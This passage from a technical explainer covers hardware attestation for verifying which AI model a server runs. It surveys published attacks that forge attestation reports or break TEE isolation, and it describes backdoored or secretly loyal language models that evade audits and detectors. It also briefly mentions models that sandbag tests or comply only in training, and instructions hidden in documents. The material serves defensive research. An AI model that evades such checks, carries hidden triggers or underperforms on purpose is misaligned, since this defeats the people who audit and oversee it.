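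Hashing is also slow in the AMD version, at 1.51 milliseconds for each 4 KB page. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take more than 14 hours to load. This is mostly a problem with the current implementation, since ordinary processors can hash over a gigabyte a second. A better design could check the weights with a hash tree whose root hash the customer already knows, and keep EXIA's record for the requests. A short request fits in one page, so hashing it would add only about 1.5 milliseconds.

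Huang and colleagues measured small slowdowns on small models. Inference with two image classifiers took 0.5% to 18.3% longer on AMD hardware, and the slowdown was smallest when the program processed many images together. Training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights took 0.47% longer, but that test ran on an emulated Penglai machine.

None of the tests used an accelerator, and adding one would be difficult. If the accelerator remained outside the protected environment, every result it sent back would count as an input, and the hospital couldn't compute the expected record without running the 70-billion-weight model itself. The accelerator would therefore have to be inside the protected environment, and the trusted layer would also have to control everything that enters the accelerator's memory.

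## What happens when the isolation or the attestation fails?

A matching hash and a fresh report protect the hospital only if the processor keeps the host out of the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and signs only true reports. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated both safeguards on Intel and AMD servers. The damage depends on whether the attacker can run altered code unnoticed, read protected memory or sign false reports.

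An attacker who can alter a running CVM can make the model verifier approve the quantized copy, or replace the weights after the original ones pass the check. The attestation report still looks right because it describes the CVM's state at launch. But the attacker must repeat the work on each server.

Even when a model's weights are public, checking its integrity depends on keeping the CVM's protected memory secret. That memory holds the private key that decrypts the hospital's records, and an attacker who copies the key can read the records and send back answers from any model.

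False reports are worse. Suppose the hosting firm has obtained the signing key of one genuine processor and runs the quantized model on an ordinary, unprotected server. When the hospital's challenge arrives, a short program writes a report with the approved firmware measurements, the root hash of the original model, the hospital's nonce and a public key that the firm has just created, then signs it with the stolen key. All the appraiser's comparisons succeed because the firm can put any value in any field. The hospital then encrypts its records with the firm's public key, so the firm can read them.

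The firm doesn't need to load the original model or attack the verifier. It can falsely attest to any model hash on as many machines as it likes, and the extracted key could come from a processor in another country. A key service that releases private weights would accept the same false report.

### Tapping a server's memory

A CVM's encrypted data travels from the processor to the memory modules, which are separate parts plugged into the motherboard. Intel's SGX once offered stronger memory protection on PCs. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that server chips gave up the ability to detect altered or replayed memory, and that Intel also switched to a simpler form of encryption to protect 1 TB instead of 512 MB. This encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, so somebody watching the connection can't read the data but can see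 when a value recurs. If a program reads different parts of memory depending on a secret key, the pattern can reveal the key.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the boards for two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000.

| Attack | Cost | Protection attacked | What the researchers obtained |
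|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory | A key that signs SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, also with DDR4 | Power to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | A key that signs SGX and TDX reports; a private key from inside an AMD CVM |

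WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM are all quick to carry out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain, which then sent them its master secret. Battering RAM needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers built it with colleagues in Birmingham. Intel and AMD had blocked an earlier attack by the same team in software, but Battering RAM exploits the hardware itself.

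TEE.fail matters most for the rented server because it works against TDX. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They used it to extract the signing key from a fully updated machine. According to the forum post, a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

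On AMD's newest server chips, the researchers extracted a private key from a standard cryptography library running inside a CVM. An attacker could use that key to impersonate that CVM, but not to sign AMD's attestation reports. Trust in an NVIDIA graphics card depends on the processor's protected environment, so once the researchers could forge Intel's report, they could present a genuine report from a card in a different computer without breaking NVIDIA's key. They ran an unprotected language-model service that passed both checks.

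Physical access to the cards is also a risk. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the direct links between cards. The model in the example needs two 80 GB cards, so to stay protected, traffic between them would have to take a slower route through the host. NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both the memory and the links, but on its B300 servers the host still manages the switches that connect the cards. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can't yet use attestation to check the switches' management software, its settings or the routes it has programmed.

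### Attacks through software alone

Intel and AMD promise to protect a confidential virtual machine from a malicious host, so an attack that needs only software breaks that promise. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes one on the interconnect that joins the parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the interconnect's routing rules. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, but its security processor, which enforces the protections and signs the attestation reports, relied on those routes when it wrote to memory.

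By changing the rules, the researchers diverted the writes that set up a table of which memory belongs to which CVM. The incomplete table no longer kept the host out, so they could read and change a CVM's memory, forge attestation reports and switch on debugging in a running CVM. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and planned to list it as a vulnerability. *BreakFAST* (2026) presents another attack through the same interconnect, this time by making the security processor perform privileged writes.

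A host can also interfere with a CVM without forging anything. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on the part of AMD's processors that tracks a program's stack, the memory that holds its return addresses and temporary data. The attack can corrupt data or divert a program inside the CVM. AMD has issued an update with a higher version number, so an appraiser can require it.

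Side channels leak information through the hardware that host and guest share. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built TDXRay to study such leaks from Intel TDX, whose intended uses include private AI inference. The host watches memory activity and timing instead of reading the encrypted data. Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that programs can prevent the leak by not letting secrets determine which memory they access. Hashing a public model needs no secrets, so the leak matters mainly for the code that handles the CVM's private key and the hospital's questions.

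### When the version number can't be trusted

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger reports from new firmware. Each processor has a root secret s₂₅₅, from which it computes one secret per version:

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ).

Firmware at version 5 receives only a value derived from s₅. An attacker who breaks it can compute s₄ and the values below it, but can't reverse the hash to get s₆. If the appraiser accepts only version 6 or later, a key stolen through version 5 is useless. The real processor repeats this for its bootloader, its SEV firmware and its microcode, the low-level instructions that control the main processor cores.

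The design fails if somebody gets the root secret, because every version's secret is derived from it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered this secret on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw, ran their own code on the security processor, and used a second flaw to extract the secret. They could then sign reports for any version, including ones AMD had not yet released. They didn't have to open the server, because its remote management system can install old firmware.

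AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says that a 2021 update already fixed the flaw in the first step. According to Shen and Qin, AMD saw no need to act on the second step because it depends on the first. This is a weak answer because the host chooses the firmware and can install a version from before the fix. The version secrets were supposed to expose such a rollback, but the attack defeats them. A hospital that doesn't trust the hosting firm should probably refuse reports from Milan processors, whatever firmware version they show.

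### Does physical access count?

Intel and AMD never offered to prevent physical attacks. Intel points out that it described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, and it doesn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the company's newer Xeon processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both rule out a fix.

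Intel offers a memory mode on recent chips that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode is meant to detect tampering, but TEE.fail only needs to observe memory traffic. Intel told the TEE.fail team that a microcode update can't change the encryption hardware, so affected servers will probably stay vulnerable as long as they are in use.

AMD has sometimes released fixes for attacks it considers out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a physical attack that could run code on the security processor. AMD called the attack out of scope but had already released fixes for its server chips in November and December 2025.

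The vendors' answer is reasonable if the server is in a large cloud. The forum post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, so an attacker would need help from several people inside. In the running example, the company has a motive to serve a cheaper model but has no physical access to the rented server, so attestation is a good safeguard against cheating unless the hosting firm's staff help the company.

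The answer is much less convincing when the company owns the server, because the company then has both the motive and the access. The same is true when a provider sends private weights to a customer's own machines. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use protected hardware to avoid trusting the operator, although the hardware's makers assume the operator can be trusted with physical security.

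Guards also help only if the appraiser knows that the server is inside the guarded site. An ordinary TDX report shows that a processor is genuine but not where it is. According to the forum post, anyone can download Google's published firmware, run it on a machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud. The company could therefore buy an Intel server, take its time extracting the key, and sign reports for a machine that it claims is in the data centre.

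The most direct remedy is a list of approved processors. The hosting firm tells the appraiser which processors it keeps in the secure building, and the appraiser rejects reports from all others, even genuine ones. Intel says owners can already show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates. It has also specified a standard signed statement for this purpose, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, but according to the forum post, the software isn't available yet and AMD has announced nothing equivalent. Microsoft's Azure already adds its own signature to show that a CVM runs in its cloud, but this requires customers to trust more Microsoft software.

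If the hosting firm won't sign such statements, outsiders can try to establish a machine's location themselves. A project called Proof of Cloud sends witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular processors, but this doesn't scale well because they have to check each one. The paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a CVM's report to a security chip in a known data centre. The project also plans to adopt this method but hasn't deployed it.

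A list of processors doesn't help if the attacker takes the key from one of them. This is a particular problem with Milan, because the hosting firm can carry out that attack remotely. To check integrity, the hospital could add a second firm running the same model, send both firms the same test questions, and investigate if the answers differ. One honest firm is enough to reveal the substitution, though the comparison has to allow for small numerical differences between machines. Sending both firms real patient records would be a bad idea, because either could leak them.

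### Mistakes that need no broken hardware

Many failures come from how people configure and maintain the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several that would let an attacker bypass hardware that works correctly.

Isolation fails most simply when debug mode is on. Developers use this mode to look inside a protected environment, and an attacker can do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that if a machine in debug mode can get the key to private weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the protected environment too. The appraiser should check the debug setting in the attestation report and reject any machine that has it on.

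A measurement can also stay approved after the software it describes has been replaced. Suppose the company replaces the flawed version 6 of the verifier with version 7 but leaves version 6 on the approved list. The hosting firm can start version 6 again, exploit its bug and still send an accurate report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The appraiser should remove the old measurement as soon as version 7 is running everywhere, or immediately if the bug is serious, even if that interrupts the service.

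The appraiser should also set a minimum version for the software beneath the verifier. AMD fixed a flaw that could let a malicious administrator load altered microcode, and guests can confirm through attestation that the machine has the fix. But a fix doesn't always change the version number. In its August 2026 notice, AMD says that the corrected Milan package kept the old bootloader version, and it lists a separate status bit for the fix. An appraiser that checked only the bootloader version couldn't tell a fixed machine from a vulnerable one.

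Some attackers will target the policy instead. A person who can edit the appraiser's list can approve a verifier that accepts every file, just as an administrator could rewrite a key service's rules. An attacker might get that access by tricking an administrator, stealing an access token or recruiting a staff member. A sensible defence is to require two people, preferably from different organisations, to sign each change, and to record the changes in a public log. The hospital could then see that somebody had added an unfamiliar measurement the night before.

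### A compromised build system

An attacker who controls the build system can insert code while the system builds the verifier's image from source. The company then measures the altered image and publishes the hash as the reference value. Secure boot, measurement and attestation all work correctly, and every report matches that value.

An independent rebuild exposes the change only if every stage of the build is reproducible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three stages for a typical protected program: compiling the program, packing it into a container, and packing the container into the protected environment's image. If the last stage adds a timestamp, for example, two honest builders will get different hashes, and nobody can tell from the hashes alone whether a timestamp or malicious code caused the difference.

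Hashes can match even when the image is compromised, because a compromised tool that all the builders share, such as a compiler, can give them all the same bad image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which reported that tools for building SGX programs were hosted on an unencrypted website, where anyone controlling the connection could have replaced them. Builders should therefore get their tools by separate routes and check the tools' signatures. They should also leave out every library that the verifier doesn't need, since each one is another place to hide a change.

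Cloud firmware is often the gap in this defence. Google publishes and signs its firmware for CVMs, but according to the forum post, outsiders can't rebuild it because Google keeps the source and some of the tools private.

These checks can fail if the appraiser overlooks an input. Shen and Qin describe research in which a malicious host put code into the tables that describe a guest's hardware, and the guest's kernel ran it. TDX firmware can measure these tables, but according to the forum post, Google publishes no signed reference values for them. The hospital's appraiser would have to work out the right values itself or reject tables it doesn't recognise.

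### An appraiser that accepts too much

Attestation fails if the appraiser checks the evidence badly. If it doesn't confirm that a certificate leads back to the processor's manufacturer, an attacker can sign a report with their own key and certificate. The error doesn't show in daily use, because genuine reports still pass. Operators therefore need to test the appraiser with reports it should reject, including ones with an old nonce, an altered measurement or a signature from the wrong key.

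The hospital could also use several appraisers and send its records only if all of them agree. Separate teams should write the appraisers, since two that use the same faulty library will make the same mistake. More appraisers mean more false alarms and delays, but that seems acceptable for patient records.

Appraisers that work correctly would all accept a report signed with a stolen key, however many of them checked it. In the TEE.fail tests, a forged report passed Automata, a verification service that many blockchain projects use. Automata's signature check had worked as intended. According to the forum post, every affected network that published a response either already controlled who could join or began to do so afterwards.

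Revocation is the other remedy for a stolen key. The key stops working once the manufacturer or the appraiser puts the processor's certificate on a rejection list. But somebody first has to learn of the theft, and a careful thief would use the key sparingly to avoid detection. Under Intel's ownership scheme, resetting a processor gives it a new identity and invalidates old endorsements, so a hosting firm could reset its processors at intervals without waiting for evidence of an attack. However, a thief who still has access could extract the new key.

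### Trust in chip makers and in cryptography

If a chip maker certified a fake signing key, because of a break-in or a secret government order, no appraiser could tell it from a real one. The forum post also suggests that Intel and AMD keep copies of their processors' root keys and that a court or agency could demand them, though it labels this as speculation.

Outsiders also have limited ways to check the hardware. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study Intel's interconnect too, but gave up because Intel's checks are secret and undocumented. They made progress on AMD's because AMD had published enough documentation and source code. The fact that more attacks have been published on AMD's interconnect is therefore poor evidence that Intel's is safer. Requiring approval from machines with processors by two different makers would reduce dependence on either maker, but the graphics cards in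 both machines would probably still come from NVIDIA.

The whole chain also depends on secure hash functions and signatures. To replace the published 140 GB model, an attacker has to find a different model with the same SHA-256 hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force. A dishonest publisher needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because it can choose both models. It can look for any harmless and harmful pair with the same hash, then submit the harmless model for inspection and ship the other. A mathematical shortcut could lower either number, and in older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, the publisher's attack became practical first.

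A break in the signature method would do more damage. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves. Anyone who could compute an ECDSA private key from its public key could forge reports for every affected processor without physical access to any of them. They could also forge the signatures of model makers who use ECDSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute these private keys, but it would weaken hash functions much less.

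Some of these parts are easier to replace than others. A model's maker can list hashes from two unrelated functions in the manifest, so that an attacker has to defeat both. A new verifier image can add a new signature method. But if the method the processor uses to sign its reports fails, the hospital has to wait for the chip maker to supply new firmware or, where the method is fixed in the hardware, a new processor.

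## What does a successful check leave unproved?

If the hardware is sound, the keys are safe and the appraiser makes no mistakes, a successful check shows that the hospital's server runs exactly the 140 GB model that the maker published. The hospital still doesn't know whether the model's answers will be good or safe, because the reference value came from the maker, who can sign a bad model without knowing it.

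### A backdoored model with a valid signature

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. For a trigger T, the probability of an answer y to an input x is

p(y | x) = p_planted(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise.

An outsider might want the hospital's model to recommend one company's drug whenever a patient record contains a certain phrase. The outsider could post web pages that pair the phrase with the drug, and the model's maker might collect them with the rest of its training text. This may not take many pages, since *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites an experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with up to 13 billion weights.

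The maker tests the finished model, finds nothing wrong and signs it. The signature is valid, and the transparency log correctly shows that the maker's own account produced it. Anyone who rebuilds the disk image gets the published root hash, because the backdoor is already in the files they download. The model verifier accepts every block, and the processor correctly reports the root hash. If the hosting firm removed the backdoor by retraining the model, the verifier would reject the repaired version.

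The check becomes useful again once somebody discovers the backdoor. Every copy of the release has the same hash, so the hospital can tell at once whether its server is affected.

Random testing has almost no chance of finding a backdoor's trigger, because a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 119 trillion possible three-token triggers. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which can make the trigger harder to find. The paper warns that certifying such a model creates a false sense of security.

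Asking the model questions is a weak way to find such behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes models that are secretly loyal to a particular party and escape detection in black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send questions and read the answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which direct questioning never exposed a hidden objective under realistic conditions.

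An auditor with the weights can do more to find a backdoor's trigger. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. Microsoft has built a scanner that uses this pattern. According to AI News, it reconstructs likely triggers from such signs, and Microsoft tested it on 47 backdoored models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that doesn't run the model. It often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the model's vocabulary, which had 151,665 tokens for the largest model. But when the researchers attacked their own method, they found that someone who knows the test can train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

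Older detectors have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that they do well on standard benchmarks but much worse when the attacker trains the backdoor into the model more aggressively or more gently than usual. A clean scan is therefore decent evidence that a careless attacker hasn't planted a backdoor, but weak evidence if the attacker knows this research.

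A model can also be bad even if no one has attacked it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for a public agency using a language model to help score grant applications. The signed record would show which model and scoring rules processed an application. Bicakci stresses that the records would be equally valid if the model were poorly trained, its training data biased or the rules flawed.

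### Same weights, different answers

A model's answers depend on more than its weights. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It scored 58.9% when asked the questions directly, compared with a published 66.7% when the prompt included five worked examples, and they attribute this gap to the prompting. A quantized copy scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% in three set-ups, and they attribute the differences to the random sampling of words.

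| Part of the system | What it can do while the weights stay the same | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving code | Change, filter or replace answers | Measure the program, its libraries and its start-up settings |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before each question) | Tell the model to favour a product or leave out warnings | Hash the text, and have somebody trustworthy read it |
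| Adapter | Change behaviour much as fine-tuning does | Hash each approved adapter and refuse all others |
| Tokenizer | Make the model read different words | Include it in the signed manifest or disk image |
| Context limit | Drop the beginning of a long patient record | Fix it in the measured settings |
| Sampling settings | Make the choice of words more or less random | Fix them, or record them with each answer |
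| Routing | Send the question to another model | Attest every model the server can call, and record which one answered |

Everything in the table except routing is a file or a setting, so a verifier can hash it as easily as the weights. Checking gets harder when the values vary between requests. For example, if each customer has their own adapter, a report made at start-up can't show which adapter produced a particular answer.

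A successful check can also miss anything that developers forgot to measure. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of a service that summarises private messages inside confidential virtual machines. The firm found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded files containing environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start, after it had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used one of these settings to load malicious code, and the attestation would still have passed. A malicious hypervisor could have exploited unmeasured tables describing the machine's hardware in a similar way. Meta fixed both problems before launch.

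In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers such omissions perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because the attacker doesn't have to break any cryptography.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes separate log entries for virtual machine images, application containers, language models, system prompts, a runtime cache, the thresholds for integrity checks and a list of trending topics. When the system loads such items after start-up, it adds proof of their log entries to the attestation that the user's phone checks. But Meta keeps the models and system prompts private, so outsiders see only their hashes.

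Routing is harder to check because the server chooses a model anew for every request. A company might send easy questions to a small model to save money. In Meta's system, a central program calls several models and connects only to environments whose attestation satisfies its policy. This shows that Meta has logged every model the program can reach, but not which one wrote a given answer. EVOLVE can record that, though so far only for small models on the main processor. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* lists model routers' choices among the problems still to solve.

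A successful check also does not cover the documents that the model reads while working. Nobody knows their contents in advance, so there is no reference value to compare them with. Bicakci gives the example of a grant applicant who hides instructions to the model in white text on a white page. His design hashes the original file, strips out hidden content, hashes the cleaned version and logs anything suspicious. He accepts that no fixed set of rules will catch every trick.

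### Attestable Audits: a test score tied to a hash

A hash doesn't measure a model's quality. One remedy is to test the model inside a TEE and have the hardware sign the result. Schnabl and colleagues designed such a system for cases where the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its data.
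2. A fresh TEE creates a key and attests it. The developer and the auditor each check the report, then send the model and the test in encrypted form.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the test's code can interfere with the measurements.
4. The TEE signs a record that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.
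5. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches this record, hashes the model it has received and shuts down if the hashes differ. It then signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

The published pseudocode for the fourth step signs the hashes of the model and the test but leaves out the score. Anyone who builds the system has to add the score to the signed data, or a dishonest operator could publish a different score alongside a genuine signature.

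The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with four processor cores and no accelerator. Memory was tight, so Schnabl and colleagues used the Llama model quantized to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared it with the 16-bit model on an ordinary graphics card:

| | Quantized model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 58.9% |
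| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore took about 48 times as long as the graphics card. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics card with an ordinary processor outside any enclave, and running inside the enclave roughly doubles that slowdown. At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times with confidential graphics cards, which they didn't test.

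Their system also lets a developer audit the quantized model and serve the full one. A TEE loads the full model, quantizes it, hashes both versions and signs a statement that the quantized version came from the full one. This doesn't prove that the two behave alike, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In a separate comparison, quantization by itself made little difference, with the 4-bit and 8-bit versions getting 56.2% and 57.5% of their valid exam answers right. But a developer who knows that the audit will use the quantized model could try to train a model that misbehaves only at full precision, so it is safer to serve the audited version.

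### PAL\*M: attesting how a model was made

Slightly earlier, *Laminator* (2024) introduced the first software framework for attesting such properties, using Intel's SGX. A small script inside the enclave hashed the inputs and outputs of a task such as training or testing, and the hardware signed the hashes. Developers could then publish evidence for the figures in a model card, the usual summary of a model's training and test results. Laminator handled small classifiers but was too slow for large language models, which need an accelerator.

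*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 card. When someone requests an operation such as fine-tuning, PAL\*M brings the inputs into protected memory, hashes them, runs the operation and hashes the result. For fine-tuning, the inputs include the original model, tokenizer, settings, dataset and any adapter. The attestation report covers the name of the operation, the requester's challenge, all the hashes and the graphics card's own report.

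These reports form a chain, because the output of one operation is an input of the next. The hospital could check that the model answering its questions was quantized from a particular fine-tuned model, and that this model was fine-tuned on a particular dataset. The chain wouldn't reveal that the dataset contained poisoned documents, but if investigators later found some, it would show which models had been trained on them.

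Training data need a special kind of hash. A large dataset stays on the untrusted disk, and the training program reads its records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes of the records instead:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n), modulo a large prime.

PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it, so the host can't change the record between the check and its use. It multiplies the hashes together, and because multiplication gives the same result in any order, every complete pass through the data gives the same value. Each record dᵢ carries its position i, so the host can't answer a request for record 5 with record 9.

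This costs about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, which matters only when the rest of the work is quick. In the tests below, the datasets stayed on disk and the Llama model had 8 billion weights:

| Operation | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a collection of books | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
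| Fine-tuning Llama | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| One answer from Llama | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A Llama chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

The paper gives lower percentages, including a headline figure of under 11% for common operations, because it divides the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. By that measure, the increase for a single answer is 66%. Hashing the 15 GB model takes most of the extra time, and a server could do this once at start-up. Asokan describes a similar time saving for Laminator, in which the enclave attests a signing key once and then uses it to sign each answer. That cut the extra time per answer to between 0.17% and 1.17%.

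PAL\*M can't yet handle the hospital's model. The prototype uses one graphics card with 94 GB of memory, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. They exclude physical attacks and side channels from PAL\*M's guarantees. Asokan adds that the guarantees become uncertain if an attacker takes over the program while it runs.

### Is a certified test worth having?

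A signed score is no better as evidence of a model's integrity than the test that produced it. The backdoored model would probably do as well on MMLU as a clean one, and the hardware would sign its score. MMLU wouldn't expose the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also mentions models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, or that comply only while they believe they are in training.

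A small test can also miss rare harmful answers, even if the model doesn't behave differently when tested. If 500 prompts produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a hospital that asked 10,000 questions a day would get about 60 harmful answers a day. This bound holds only if the hospital's questions resemble the test prompts.

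These systems still prevent a simpler kind of cheating, in which a developer tests one model and serves another. For example, a developer could earn a good score with an expensive model, then give customers a quantized version. With an attested audit, the served model's hash wouldn't match the one on record. The audit also catches honest mistakes, such as attaching a score to the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the model in control was the one that had passed the audit.

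This seems a good enough reason to use attested audits, provided customers treat the score as an ordinary test score and the developer can't hide failures. A developer who controls the host could run the test on 20 versions and block the network connection whenever the score was poor. The auditor has to send the test to each new TEE, so it can count the runs and should publish how many began.

### Interest from AI governance

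Regulators face the same problem as the hospital. Rules such as the EU's AI Act set requirements for models and their training data, but developers want to keep both secret. Attested tests would let a regulator check a claim about a model without receiving its weights. Schnabl and colleagues note that developers could pay for the tests.

Some researchers would also like to use such checks in treaties between states. Gloria Z argues that commercial demand for private AI services already funds much of the technology. But an inspector who checks one confidential virtual machine learns nothing about another on the same computer, which could run a banned model. She estimates that a data centre that hid 100 of its 10,000 accelerators could do 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one proposed treaty, in roughly 100 days. Inspectors would therefore need to account for all the data centre's computing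 power, for example by monitoring electricity use and network traffic.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rival states would trust commercial TEEs at all, because a government could pressure its own chip makers. In this Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, he considers an agreement under which states could run only models that had passed agreed tests. Developers would have to commit to hashes of the surrounding software as well as the weights. Devices on the network cables would hash the traffic, and each side would recompute random samples on hardware it trusts. A model verifier would still pass an approved model used for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, and Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to catch.
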